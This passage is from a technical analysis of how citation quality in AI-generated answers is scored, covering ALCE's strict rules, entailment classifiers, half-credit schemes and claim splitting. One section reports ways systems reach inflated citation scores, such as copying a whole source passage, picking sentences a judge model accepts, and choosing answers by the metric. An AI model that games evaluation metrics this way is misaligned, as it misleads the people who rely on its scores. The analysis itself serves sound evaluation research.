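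### Sources that are too long

Length is rarely a problem with ALCE's short passages, but it can be for systems that cite whole web pages, reports or videos. Martin and colleagues, for example, consider joining several long videos computationally infeasible.

The Rensselaer script normally sets no limit on input length, and neither does *evaluator.py*, which runs the same classifier in the Citelab toolkit. If the processor runs out of memory, the Rensselaer script tries again with the input cut to 1,024 tokens. This retry is probably a local addition to ALCE's code. The hypothesis comes last in the input, and text-processing libraries normally cut from the end, so the sentence under test would be cut first. The classifier would then be scoring a premise with no hypothesis. Shortening only the premise, as Mody did, avoids this. If the second attempt also runs out of memory, the script records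 the check as unsupported, so a hardware problem lowers the citation score.

Another solution is to split the source into segments. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes an evaluation that uses segments of 512 tokens, retrieves those most relevant to a claim, and accepts the citation if any of them entails it. This keeps inputs short, but it misses support spread over two segments, and every additional segment is another chance for a false acceptance. If a classifier wrongly accepts 2% of unrelated segments and its errors are independent, it will accept an unrelated document of 20 segments about 33% of the time.

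The documentation of citeformer, a software package that checks citations with a DeBERTa model, warns about this effect. The package can split a long premise into overlapping windows and take the highest entailment score, but the option is off by default because it "inflates false positives on unrelated claims". The documentation advises users who turn it on to require a score of at least 0.7. That number is for a different model, so anyone using TRUE would need to choose a cutoff on their own labelled examples. Retrieving only a few relevant segments, as in *Cite Pretrain*, also leaves fewer chances for error.

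### Verdicts or probabilities

ALCE uses the classifier's text output and counts anything other than "1" as 0. An evaluator who uses the probability of "1" instead has to choose a cutoff.

A higher cutoff can only lower recall, but it can move precision in either direction. Precision can fall because fewer sentences pass, and every citation in a failed sentence scores zero. It can also rise, because a citation is harder to dismiss as unnecessary when the remaining passages must meet the higher cutoff without it. In the worked example, passage 2 is irrelevant to sentence 3 because passages 4 and 5 entail the sentence without it. Suppose the classifier gives passages 4 and 5 a probability of 0.65, and all three passages together 0.8. With a cutoff of 0.5, passage 2 is irrelevant. With a cutoff of 0.7, passages 4 and 5 no longer suffice, so the citation to passage 2 counts as precise. Anyone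 who changes the cutoff should therefore report both scores again.

### Why citation scores need a correctness score

A system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying. Gao and colleagues tested this on ASQA with two artificial answers. One copied the entire top search result and cited it, and the other copied only the result's first two sentences.

| Answer | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
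|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, given five passages | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Top passage, copied whole | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| First two sentences of the top passage | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

ChatGPT's precision is 72.5 in the paper's main results but 63.0 in the table for this test, with no explanation for the difference. Copying scores far higher than either figure. A passage contains every sentence copied from it, so when the whole passage is copied, the 0.6 points missing from a perfect score are probably due to mistakes by the classifier or the sentence splitter.

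Correctness here is the share of expected short answers that appear word for word in the text. MAUVE measures fluency by comparing the generated texts with human-written ones, and it is sensitive to length. Copying the whole passage lowers correctness by only about five points, so the main sign of this shortcut is its low fluency score, which results from the text's unnatural length. The other shortcut, the two-sentence answer, is as fluent as ChatGPT's but contains less than half as many of the expected answers. On ELI5, where correctness is the share of reference claims that the answer entails, copying the top passage scores 3.0 and ChatGPT scores 12.0.

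Real systems can use milder versions of the same trick. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes a template that came second of 11 teams in a 2026 contest for writing fact-checking articles. The template copied one sentence from each source and put "According to" and the website's name in front of it. The team ran the contest's judge, a small Llama model, on the copied sentences and looked for replacements when it rejected one. In preliminary tests on only 29 and 50 articles, articles written by language models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters scored 0.026 and 0.070 lower than the plain template on a scale from 0 to 1. The contest score averaged citation precision, citation recall, the share of sources cited, and agreement with a human-written article. The team finished 0.062 behind the winner, whose citations scored much better.

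Using the metric to choose among several answers also raises the score. When Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each ASQA question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall, ChatGPT's recall rose from 73.6 to 84.8. Correctness stayed about the same, at 40.2.

Citation quality and correctness can move in opposite directions. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to select quotations from its sources before answering. On ELI5, its citation F1 was 56.92, compared with 48.22 for ChatGPT, but it covered only 9.18% of the reference claims, compared with 12.47% for ChatGPT. In ALCE, ChatGPT covered more of the claims closed-book (18.6%) than when it was given passages (12.0%), but its closed-book citation recall was lower, at 15.5 compared with 51.1.

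## How the scoring rules treat partial support

Under ALCE's rules, one unsupported detail is enough to give a sentence a recall of 0 and all its citations a precision of 0.

Suppose two systems each write ten sentences, with four facts and one citation in each. The first system's sources support three of the facts in every sentence and leave out something minor, such as the month of an event. The second system cites unrelated pages that support none of its facts. Both systems get a recall of 0 and a precision of 0, although the first system's sources support 30 of its 40 facts.

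Real systems get some sentences entirely right, so they seldom tie at 0. The choice of rule can still decide which of them comes out ahead:

| | Full support | Partial support | No support | Recall, strict | Recall, half credit for partial support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 sentences | 5 sentences | 0 sentences | 50% | 75% |
| System B | 6 sentences | 0 sentences | 4 sentences | 60% | 60% |

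Replacing the classifier with human annotators wouldn't change the strict scores. Liu and colleagues use their annotators' partial-support labels only for precision, and only when the citations together fully support the sentence. The sentence about Macquarie Island, whose source covers the humidity but not the location, scores 0 for recall and precision under both their rules and ALCE's.

### When a partly supporting citation counts

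When a sentence is fully supported, the score of a partly supporting citation depends on what the other citations cover. The cycling sentence, which mentions both better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, illustrates the possible outcomes.

If one source covers the heart and the other covers cholesterol, neither alone entails the sentence. Removing either citation leaves the sentence without full support, so ALCE keeps both.

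If one source covers both benefits and the other covers only cholesterol, the first fully supports the sentence on its own and the second does not. The second citation is therefore "irrelevant", and precision is 1/2.

ALCE can also mark a partial citation irrelevant when other partial citations together support the whole sentence. Suppose the sentence adds a third benefit, stronger leg muscles. One source covers the heart and cholesterol, another covers the muscles, and the last covers only the heart. ALCE marks the last one irrelevant, even though it supports the claim about the heart.

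ALCE can mark duplicate citations irrelevant even when the sentence needs one of them. Suppose two sources support the half of a sentence about the heart, and a third supports the half about cholesterol. ALCE tests citations by removing them one at a time. Removing either heart source leaves the other to support that half, so ALCE marks both irrelevant and precision is 1/3. Deleting both would leave that half without a source, so ALCE's scores don't show which citations an editor could delete together.

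Some partial support arises only because the rules score whole sentences. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence about cups made of glass or plastic, with one citation directly after "glass" and another after "plastic". Each source may fully support the words before its citation, but the rules compare it with the whole sentence. If the writer then cites a third page that covers both materials, ALCE marks the first two citations irrelevant, and the carefully cited sentence gets a precision of 1/3.

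### Three rules for precision

Liu and colleagues calculate precision from human labels:

precision = (*T*<sub>full</sub> + *T*<sub>part</sub>) / *N*

*N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *T*<sub>full</sub> is the number that fully support their sentences. *T*<sub>part</sub> is the number of partly supporting citations in sentences whose citations give full support together, though none does alone.

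Gao and colleagues gave the annotators who checked ALCE a more generous definition of precision than the automatic score uses. Under this definition, a citation is precise if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation supports at least part of that sentence, regardless of what the other citations cover.

| Sources cited for the cycling sentence | ALCE, automatic | Liu and colleagues | ALCE's annotators |
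|---|---|---|---|
| One on the heart, one on cholesterol | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| One on both benefits, one on cholesterol | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| Two on the heart, one on cholesterol | 1/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| With muscles added: one on the heart and cholesterol, one on muscles, one on the heart | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| One on the heart only | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0/1 |

The worked example with six citations gives a different precision under each rule. Suppose passage 2 partially supports both sentence 1 and sentence 3. The automatic rule rejects it both times, so precision is 3/6. Liu and colleagues would reject it in sentence 1, where passage 1 is enough, but accept it in sentence 3, where no passage is enough alone, so precision would be 4/6. ALCE's annotators would accept it both times, for 5/6. Recall is 2/3 throughout, so F1 is 0.57, 0.67 or 0.74, even though the reading of the sources is the same in each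 case.

With a perfect classifier, the automatic rule should accept a citation that the human rules reject only when the statement depends on combining sources. For example, a statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album came out might cite one source for his date of birth and another for the month of the release. The reader needs both, so the automatic rule keeps both. But an annotator might reasonably decide that neither source alone supports any part of the statement, and both citations would then fail under the human rules. Annotation guidelines need an example like this, because the usual definition of partial support assumes that a sentence divides into pieces that each source either covers or doesn't.

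### Why the automatic rule has no partial label

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule will "falsely penalize" citations that support part of a sentence, and that Liu and colleagues' rule avoids this problem. They didn't adopt that rule because they knew of no model that could recognize partial support. In 2023 they tried prompting ChatGPT to recognize it, but they report only that the results were poor, and they left collecting training data to future work. When they compared the automatic verdicts with human labels, about a third of the "irrelevant" verdicts were wrong.

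ALCE penalizes a redundant citation unless the cited source supports the whole sentence by itself. A second source that confirms only the sentence's most important claim therefore lowers the score.

In *CiteVerifier*, Wojtasik, Dolega and Piasecki (2025) call this a key drawback of ALCE's metric. They also tested the TRUE classifier on answers to questions that each need two documents. The classifier accepted 92% of the sentences with complete evidence when they joined the cited documents, but only 39% of the correct citations when they showed it one document at a time.

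The 92% is inflated because the researchers had used the same classifier to filter the answers for their test set. The 39% is less worrying than it looks, because most of the sentences needed both documents, and a classifier that checks for full entailment should reject each document alone. ALCE would still keep many of these citations, because it also checks whether the sentence loses its support without them. The 39% matters more for anyone who uses the classifier to approve or delete citations one at a time.

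Wojtasik and colleagues propose judging each document separately with a model that accepts partial support. This avoids penalizing the two cycling sources, but every citation in a sentence can pass even when one of the sentence's claims has no source. The joined documents therefore still need a separate check.

### Changes that keep a yes-or-no classifier

An evaluator can soften ALCE's measures without a model that recognizes partial support. One change is to leave sentences that need no source out of recall. Let *R* be the set of sentences that require one:

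adjusted recall = (number of fully supported sentences in *R*) / (number of sentences in *R*)

If an answer consists of a greeting and three supported claims, exempting the greeting raises recall from 3/4 to 3/3. Someone must decide which sentences belong in *R*, and wrongly exempting a claim hides a missing citation.

The other change is a new definition of relevance. Instead of removing a citation only from the full set, the evaluator can look for any combination of the cited passages that supports the sentence with the citation and fails without it:

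*c* is relevant if, for some set *D* of the other citations, NLI(*D*, *s*) = 0 and NLI(*D* and *c* joined, *s*) = 1

The set *D* may be empty, in which case NLI(*D*, *s*) is 0 and *c* passes if it supports *s* on its own. With two sources on the heart and one on cholesterol, each heart source now passes, because it and the cholesterol source together support the whole sentence. Precision rises from 1/3 to 3/3. Three citations have only seven non-empty combinations, the same number of runs that ALCE needs for sentence 3 of the worked example.

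This definition still counts some useful citations as irrelevant. In the worked example, passage 2 adds too little to fully support sentence 3 when paired with either passage 4 or passage 5, so it remains irrelevant and precision stays at 3/6. Recall doesn't change either, so a partly supported sentence still scores 0.

### Scores with half credit

Giving credit to a half-supported sentence requires a judge with a third label. The TREC evaluations of retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search a collection and write cited answers, use such a judge. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) give a citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision divides the points by the number of citations, and weighted recall divides them by the number of sentences. In their example, an answer has three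 sentences. The first has a partly supporting citation, the second a fully supporting one, and the third none:

weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the budget only let judges read the first, so the two scores are identical if every sentence has a citation. The cycling sentence would get 0.5 for both, because the judge would never see the source on cholesterol. Judges may have rated some sentences in these data as partially supported because they didn't read the other sources.

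*MAVIS* uses the same weights but covers all the citations, so the cycling sentence gets a recall of 1. For precision, it averages the citations' separate scores within each sentence, then across sentences. Each cycling source gets 0.5, so precision is 0.5, compared with 1 in ALCE. Half credit can therefore produce a lower precision than ALCE when several sources each support part of a sentence.

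It can also make a score depend more on the judge. Human judges and GPT-4o both labelled 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage from the 2024 track:

| Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support | Score, full support only | Score, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 2,752 | 1,652 | 2,338 | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3,110 | 2,421 | 1,211 | 46.1% | 64.1% |

The gap between the judges is 5.3 points if only full support counts, and 11.0 points if partial support gets half credit. Much of the increase occurs because GPT-4o chooses "partial" over "none" more often, which doesn't affect the score when only full support counts.

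Evaluations also draw the line between those two labels differently. Under the definition of Liu and colleagues, a source that backs one fact out of five gives partial support. The grading instructions in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) require the source to support more than half of the statement, though their example of partial support is a source that covers one of two key points. Under the medical guidelines in *MedCite* (2025), an article about a class of treatments may partially support a statement about one treatment in that class, since the article covers the whole statement but too generally. Half-credit scores from two papers can therefore look comparable but measure different things.

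### The case for strict scoring

The main argument for strict scoring is that readers may assume a citation supports the whole sentence. If they don't open the source, they can't tell which part it supports.

Experiments suggest that most readers don't open the cited source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Part of the group saw random links taken from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though they trusted random links less than relevant ones. Participants checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.77%).

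Ouyang and Narechania (2026) found a similar pattern in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*. They asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine commercial systems, a task that gives people a reason to look at sources. Participants' hover and click rates on references stayed below 25% for every system, while average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The study is small, and tracking mouse movements can't detect when someone only reads the name of a source.

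Evidence from a much larger group comes from *Search Arena*, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from models with web search. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) modelled about 12,000 votes and found that people tended to prefer answers with more citations. For a sample of about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each citation supported its claim. In their model of preferences, the coefficient was 0.285 for the number of supporting citations and almost the same, 0.273, for the number of irrelevant ones. These are correlations, so some other feature of heavily cited answers may explain part of the preference.

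All this evidence concerns citations in general or irrelevant ones, not sentences that are only partly supported. Those are probably harder to catch, because a reader who does open the cited page will find part of the sentence confirmed and may stop checking.

The argument applies to partially supported statements, and so to recall. It gives much less reason to penalize a partly supporting citation in a sentence that its sources together fully support. An extra source on cholesterol may waste a reader's time, but it doesn't make an unsupported claim look supported.

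### The case for partial credit

Partial credit helps developers distinguish a system that adds one unsupported detail from one that cites the wrong pages. The first needs to write more cautiously, while the second needs better search or better matching of citations to sentences. A strict score can also stay at 0 through several improvements until the last detail has a source.

Xu and colleagues also argue that when no retrieved passage supports the whole sentence, a citation to the best partial source still helps a reader check some of it. ALCE gives that citation a precision of 0, so a system can raise its precision by removing the only useful citation. The sentence's recall is 0 either way.

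Half credit also distorts scores, because a sentence gets 0.5 whether its source supports nine of its ten facts or only one. Liu and colleagues' definition even allows the rest of the sentence to contradict the source, so a sentence that names the right drug and the wrong dose could earn half a point. An answer in which every sentence is partly supported gets the same score as one in which half the sentences are fully supported and the rest are unsupported, although the second answer has some sentences that are safe to reuse. Scoring smaller claims, as Martin and colleagues do, avoids some of these problems.

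### Which uses favour which rule

Strict recall suits answers that people will act on or republish without checking, such as medical advice, legal summaries and news. It also suits tests that a system must pass before release, which should measure how often a reader can rely on a whole sentence. Partial credit suits development and the comparison of early systems, as long as the same judge and definitions apply to all of them.

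A single evaluation can give credit for partial support on one measure and refuse credit for partial coverage on another. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 for citations. In its example, a sentence says that Jackie Robinson broke racial barriers and that racial inequality remains a concern. The cited document supports only the claim about Robinson, so the sentence earns half a point. For completeness, which measures whether an answer contains the essential points, the track gives credit only for points that the answer fully covers. An answer that partially covers a point about the Olympics and national pride earns nothing for it.

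*MedCite* treats the two senses of partial support separately, which fits the evidence on readers. For recall, its annotators decide only whether all the citations together fully support the statement. For precision, they grade each citation as full, partial or no support. A statement with an unsupported medical detail therefore fails, but a source that covers part of a well-supported statement can still count as useful. Thakur and colleagues publish the number of citations at each level, so readers can recalculate the score with a different weight for partial support.

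## Experiments on detecting partial support

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the probability the TRUE classifier assigns to "1" can distinguish full, partial and no support. They compared the classifier, which they call AutoAIS, with eight other automatic scorers.

### The data and the tests

The examples come from Liu and colleagues, who collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in February and March 2023. Annotators judged that the citation fully supported the statement in 6,616 of the 12,681 statement-citation pairs (52%), partially supported it in 1,445 (11%) and did not support it in 4,620 (36%).

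The cited web pages often run to thousands of words, and most of the scorers accept only 512 tokens, so Zhang and colleagues cut each page into chunks of at most 150 words. The annotators had copied out the sentences that supported each statement. The researchers used the Jaccard index to find the chunks that contained those sentences, and gave those chunks the page's label. The index is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

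They then ran three tests:

- **Correlation:** do the scores rise with the level of support?
- **Classification:** how well do the scores separate each pair of levels, measured by ROC AUC?
- **Ranking:** do the scores put supporting chunks above the others? A system needs this when it looks for a source after writing a sentence.

### Telling the three levels apart

The classification test gave these ROC AUC values, in percent:

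| Scorer | Type | Full against none | Full against partial | Partial against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS (the TRUE classifier) | Entailment | 92.61 | 82.31 | 73.90 |
| BERTScore | Similarity | 91.55 | 75.94 | 78.72 |
| AlignScore | Entailment | 90.79 | 81.41 | 69.78 |
| BARTScore | Similarity | 87.43 | 75.42 | 71.34 |
| SummaC-Conv | Entailment | 85.01 | 78.74 | 61.84 |
| SummaC-ZS | Entailment | 78.60 | 72.96 | 58.67 |
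| FactCC | Entailment | 68.45 | 62.58 | 56.39 |
| GPT-3.5, scoring 0, 1 or 2 | Prompted model | 57.84 | 52.79 | 55.48 |
| GPT-3.5, scoring from 0 to 1 | Prompted model | 54.80 | 54.13 | 51.60 |

The 73.90 means that the TRUE classifier ranks a random partly supporting citation above a random unsupporting one about 74 times in 100. It gets the order wrong about 26 times in 100, compared with 7 when it ranks a fully supporting citation against an unsupporting one.

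ALCE only requires separating full support from everything else. The classifier's average ROC AUC for this task, weighted by the number of partly supporting and unsupporting citations, is about 90.2, compared with 87.8 for BERTScore. Partly supporting citations make up 24% of the citations without full support but account for 43% of the classifier's ordering errors.

BERTScore is better than the classifier at separating partial support from none, probably because it averages over tokens. It matches each token of the statement with the most similar token in the source and takes the mean similarity. If the source covers half of the statement, that half still raises the score, whereas an entailment model learns to reject the whole statement. The averaging also explains why BERTScore is weaker at separating full from partial support, since one missing detail hardly lowers the score. The version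 in this test uses a DeBERTa model trained on MNLI, one of the TRUE classifier's training sets, so calling it a similarity measure is slightly misleading.

Neither scorer is accurate enough to label individual citations as partial. A ROC AUC of 74 roughly allows a cutoff that accepts two thirds of the partly supporting citations and one third of the unsupporting ones. In these data, that cutoff would correctly accept 963 partly supporting citations and wrongly accept 1,540 that support nothing.

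### Ranking possible sources

For the ranking test, a chunk earned 2 points for full support, 1 for partial and 0 for none. The measure was nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list. Both similarity measures beat every entailment model. The main paper shows the values only in a chart. The team's workshop version from two months earlier, *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), reports an nDCG over the top five chunks of 0.878 for BARTScore, 0.865 for BERTScore and 0.846 for AutoAIS.

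They suggest that irrelevant text confuses entailment models more than similarity measures. The data may also favour similarity measures, because the search engines of 2023 copied heavily. Liu and colleagues compared statements with their evidence using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and found an average score of 31.3 out of 100, with 44.1 for Bing Chat. A supporting chunk in this dataset therefore tends to look like the statement, and similarity's lead of two or three hundredths could disappear with systems that paraphrase more.

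*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap. The experiment ranked candidate sentences for 1,000 claims so that a reader could stop as soon as the sentences read so far settled the claim. A ranking scores 1 if the reader sees no unnecessary sentences, 1/2 if they see one and 1/3 if they see two. A DeBERTa model fine-tuned for NLI averaged 0.31, and a simple comparison of text embeddings averaged 0.47. GPT-4o averaged 0.75 when it chose one sentence at a time, taking into account those it had already chosen.

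The NLI model's trouble lies almost entirely with claims that need more than one sentence:

| Sentences needed to settle the claim | NLI model | Embedding similarity | GPT-4o, one sentence at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

One claim says that a scheme of compulsory national service began in 1951 and lasted until 1959. Two sentences together can settle it. One reports the first call-up notice in 1951, and the other reports a cabinet decision in 1959 to end the call-ups. The NLI model ranked the 1959 sentence second and the 1951 sentence fourteenth.

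Alt and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned NLI models score partly supporting sentences too low to rank them above neutral ones. The table fits that explanation, but they didn't measure those scores directly. Their method also has to classify the evidence as supporting or refuting the claim before ranking it, and a mistake there also spoils the ranking. The experiment didn't include the TRUE classifier, but anyone using an entailment model to find sources for a sentence that combines several facts should expect it to miss some useful sources.

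### Why the two versions disagree on correlation

The metric with the highest Spearman correlation with the human labels differs between the two versions of the 2024 study. In the main paper, AutoAIS is highest at 0.639, and SummaC-Conv has 0.444. In the workshop version, SummaC-Conv is highest with the same 0.444, and AutoAIS has 0.407.

The workshop figures are partial correlations, which remove the influence of another variable, but the paper doesn't name it. The adjustment changes the Spearman correlation of every scorer that appears in both versions except SummaC-Conv. AlignScore, for example, falls from 0.488 to 0.275. SummaC-Conv has the same Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations in both, to three decimal places. Most likely, its row was never adjusted, in which case its lead over AutoAIS comes from comparing two different statistics.

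The rank correlations also seem inconsistent with the classification results. Both depend only on the order of the scores, so the three ROC AUC values and the number of citations at each support level imply a particular Kendall correlation. The implied correlation for AutoAIS is about 0.58, close to the 0.547 in the main paper, but for BERTScore it is about 0.56, while the paper reports 0.170. The two tests probably used different sets of examples, perhaps one chunk for each citation in one test and every chunk in the other.

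The classification results are safer to quote because they barely changed between versions. In the workshop paper, Zhang and colleagues report AutoAIS scores of 92.65 for distinguishing full support from none, 82.31 for full from partial, and 74.21 for partial from none.

### What the probability of "1" measures

Zhang and colleagues show three of the classifier's errors. In one, a fully supported sentence scored only 0.055, apparently because of an unclear reference. The other two involve partial support.

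In one of these, the statement is "Love leads to growth while being in love is about ownership". The cited passage quotes someone saying that growing to love the real person, strengths and weaknesses included, can make a wonderful difference to a relationship. The annotator called this partial support, and the classifier gave it a probability of 0.0004.

A value near 0 is correct because the probability measures confidence in full entailment, not the share of content supported, and nothing in the passage mentions ownership. The human label is debatable. Growing to love someone isn't the same as love leading to growth, so a stricter annotator might have found no support.

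The opposite error involves a statement about treatments for carpal tunnel syndrome, including wrist splinting. The cited text covers the same subject but doesn't mention the treatments named in the statement, and the annotator marked it as no support. But the classifier gave it a score that Zhang and colleagues describe as indicating partial support. Any cutoff between the scores in these two examples would accept this source and reject the one that gives some support.

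Close wording also causes errors in newer evaluators. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five of them, not including TRUE, on 11 datasets. In summarization and long-form question answering, the evaluators caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most word pairs with their source. They also tended to reject supported claims that used different words from the source.

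Rescaling the probabilities can make a score look even more like a degree of support. The NLI pipeline in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) ignores the neutral probability and compares only entailment with contradiction. For one clinical claim, 97% of the probability was neutral. Rescaling the remaining 3% gave an entailment score of 0.551, just above the cutoff of 0.52, so the pipeline labeled the claim "Support" when the right label was "Not Enough Evidence". Of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence, the pipeline wrongly labeled 978 as supported or contradicted. In 61.5% of those errors, more than 90% of the probability was neutral.

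An evaluator who wants to measure the degree of support has to ask for it explicitly. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) uses an annotation prompt with a scale from −1, where the evidence fully refutes the claim, to 1, where it fully supports it. Scores from 0.1 to 0.9 mean that the claim is partly supported and some evidence is missing. Even this scale mixes degree of support with probability, because it defines 0 as the claim being equally likely to be true or false.

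### How far to trust the labels

The annotators judged whole pages, with the question and the rest of the answer in view, while the scorers were given one chunk and one sentence. Suppose a page supports one fact in its first paragraph and another 800 words later. The annotator marks the page as full support and copies out both sentences. Any chunk that inherits this label contains only half of the support, so a low score from the classifier would be correct but count as an error. This could make the classifier look worse than it is at separating full from partial support.

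Moving the annotators' labels onto chunks leaves other gaps. The guidelines let annotators leave the evidence blank if the support came from an image or from the article as a whole, so in those cases there is no sentence to match. Annotators also copied only the smallest set of sentences that justified their decision. If another chunk of the page repeats the fact, it may count as irrelevant in the ranking test, and a scorer that correctly ranks it high loses points. The paper also doesn't explain which chunk represents a page that supports nothing.

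Godbole and Jia tested how chunking affects an evaluator by running the same 7-billion-parameter model on whole documents and on 500-token chunks. With chunks, the model labeled claims as supported 6% less often on average. The effect was strongest where chunk boundaries separated words that the claim shared with its source. In those cases, more than 10% of verdicts changed from supported to unsupported on 8 of the 11 datasets, while changes in the other direction always stayed below 5%. Chunks of 150 words, which are much shorter, would probably separate more of the evidence.

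The small number of partial cases is a lesser problem. With 1,445 cases, the sampling error on the 73.90 is about 1.6 points either way if the pairs are treated as independent, which is too small to explain BERTScore's lead of nearly five points.

The "partial" label is less reliable than the sample. Most of the pairs had a single annotator, and judges disagree most about partial support. In the 2024 TREC data, Thakur and colleagues found that human judges and GPT-4o both chose "partial" for 11.9% of the 6,742 pairs, or about 800. These were just under half of the pairs that the human judges labeled partial and a third of those that GPT-4o did. By comparison, GPT-4o agreed with about three quarters of the human "full" labels. Some apparent failures to detect partial support may therefore be disagreements about what counts as partial.

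### Results from newer models and data

The GPT-3.5 graders performed near chance, but they used a model released in January 2024. Their results are weak evidence of how the language models that evaluators would use today would perform.

Partial support remained difficult for later models. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built 161,174 examples from a database of linked facts. To make a partly supporting citation, they deleted one of the facts the answer needed. In one example, the answer says that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the source says only that he stars in the film. They measured F1 for each label, which combines how many of the label's cases a model finds with how often the model is right when it uses the label. Among models without special training, GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt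 had the best F1 for partial support, at 0.52. Its F1 for full support was 0.79. The models often labelled partial support as full.

After fine-tuning on these examples, a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model reached an F1 of 0.92 for partial support, but it scored only 0.24 on 215 examples from ALCE that Hu and colleagues had labelled by hand. Further training on a few of those examples raised its score to 0.36. The model had probably learned to spot a deleted fact in generated text, which is easier than judging real citations. The TRUE classifier can give some information about partial support if an evaluator first breaks the sentence into claims. On 200 partly supported answers, it judged 44% of the separate facts to be supported, compared with 58% for human annotators and 84% for GPT-4.

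Anyone applying such results to citations first needs to check what the test labels mean. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) uses "partially supported" for an answer that omits some of the reference text. Every claim in such an answer may be correct, so doing well on this label shows that a judge can detect omissions, not that it can detect unsupported details.

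Partial support may also be more common now than in the search engines of 2023, where citations that supported nothing outnumbered partial ones by three to one. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well language models back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. As judged by a language model, the quotations fully supported 33.8% to 79.0% of the claims, depending on the model tested. For most models, the quotations at least partially supported the vast majority of claims and rarely contradicted them.

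This shift matters because the TRUE classifier's accuracy depends on the kinds of failure in the data. Its ROC AUC for separating full support from everything else is about 90.2 with the 2023 mix of failures, most of which were easy to recognize. It would be 82.3 if every failure were a case of partial support.

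## Splitting sentences into claims before scoring

The TRUE classifier has no label for partial support, but an evaluator can work around this by splitting each sentence into claims. The classifier checks every claim against the cited passages, and the score reflects how many pass.

Splitting also makes the input more like the short claims in the classifier's training datasets, which include SNLI. According to *Atomic-SNLI* (2026), 89.2% of the 9,824 hypotheses in the SNLI test set contain only one fact.

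### One sentence with three claims

Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WiCE*, illustrate the method with a Wikipedia sentence about the Statue of Liberty. A language model splits the sentence into three claims, and an entailment model gives each a probability of support. In paraphrase:

1. A broken shackle and chain lie at her feet: 0.80.
2. She walks forward: 0.10.
3. This commemorates the recent abolition of slavery: 0.80.

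With a cutoff of 0.5, the source supports two of the three claims. The sentence's score depends on what the evaluator does with that result:

| Way of scoring | Result |
|---|---|
| Strict: every claim must pass | 0 |
| Graded: share of claims that pass | 2/3 |
| Three-level label | Partial support |
| Three-level label with half credit | 0.5 |

The graded score has a simple formula:

graded recall(*s*) = (number of claims in *s* that the cited passages entail) / (number of claims in *s*)

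To score a whole answer, an evaluator can average this over sentences or pool all the claims. Martin and colleagues pool them, which gives long sentences more weight. They check each claim against the documents its sentence cites and average the results. They call this average "precision", although it's closer to what ALCE calls "recall".

Kamoi and colleagues instead use the split to reach a better yes-or-no verdict on the whole sentence. They combine the claims' probabilities with a harmonic mean, 3 / (1/0.80 + 1/0.10 + 1/0.80) = 0.24, so the sentence fails. An ordinary average would be 0.57, and the sentence would pass despite its unsupported claim. Taking the lowest probability would also fail it, but then one mistake by the model could make a well-supported sentence fail.

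### Which claims each citation supports

Checking each passage against each claim shows what every citation contributes, as in the cycling sentence with three benefits:

| Source | Heart | Cholesterol | Leg muscles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and cholesterol | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leg muscles | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Heart only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

ALCE marks the last source irrelevant. If a citation only has to support one claim, all three citations count and precision rises from 2/3 to 3/3. A citation can also count toward precision when the sentence as a whole lacks support. For example, if the sentence cites only the source on the heart, its precision is 1/1 and its graded recall is 1/3, so a system gains nothing by deleting a useful but incomplete citation.

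Some claims still need several passages, like the one about George Harrison's age when his album came out. An evaluator can handle these by applying ALCE's test to each claim. A citation then counts if the passages jointly support at least one claim that the citation entails alone or that the other passages together don't entail.

### Prompting a language model to split

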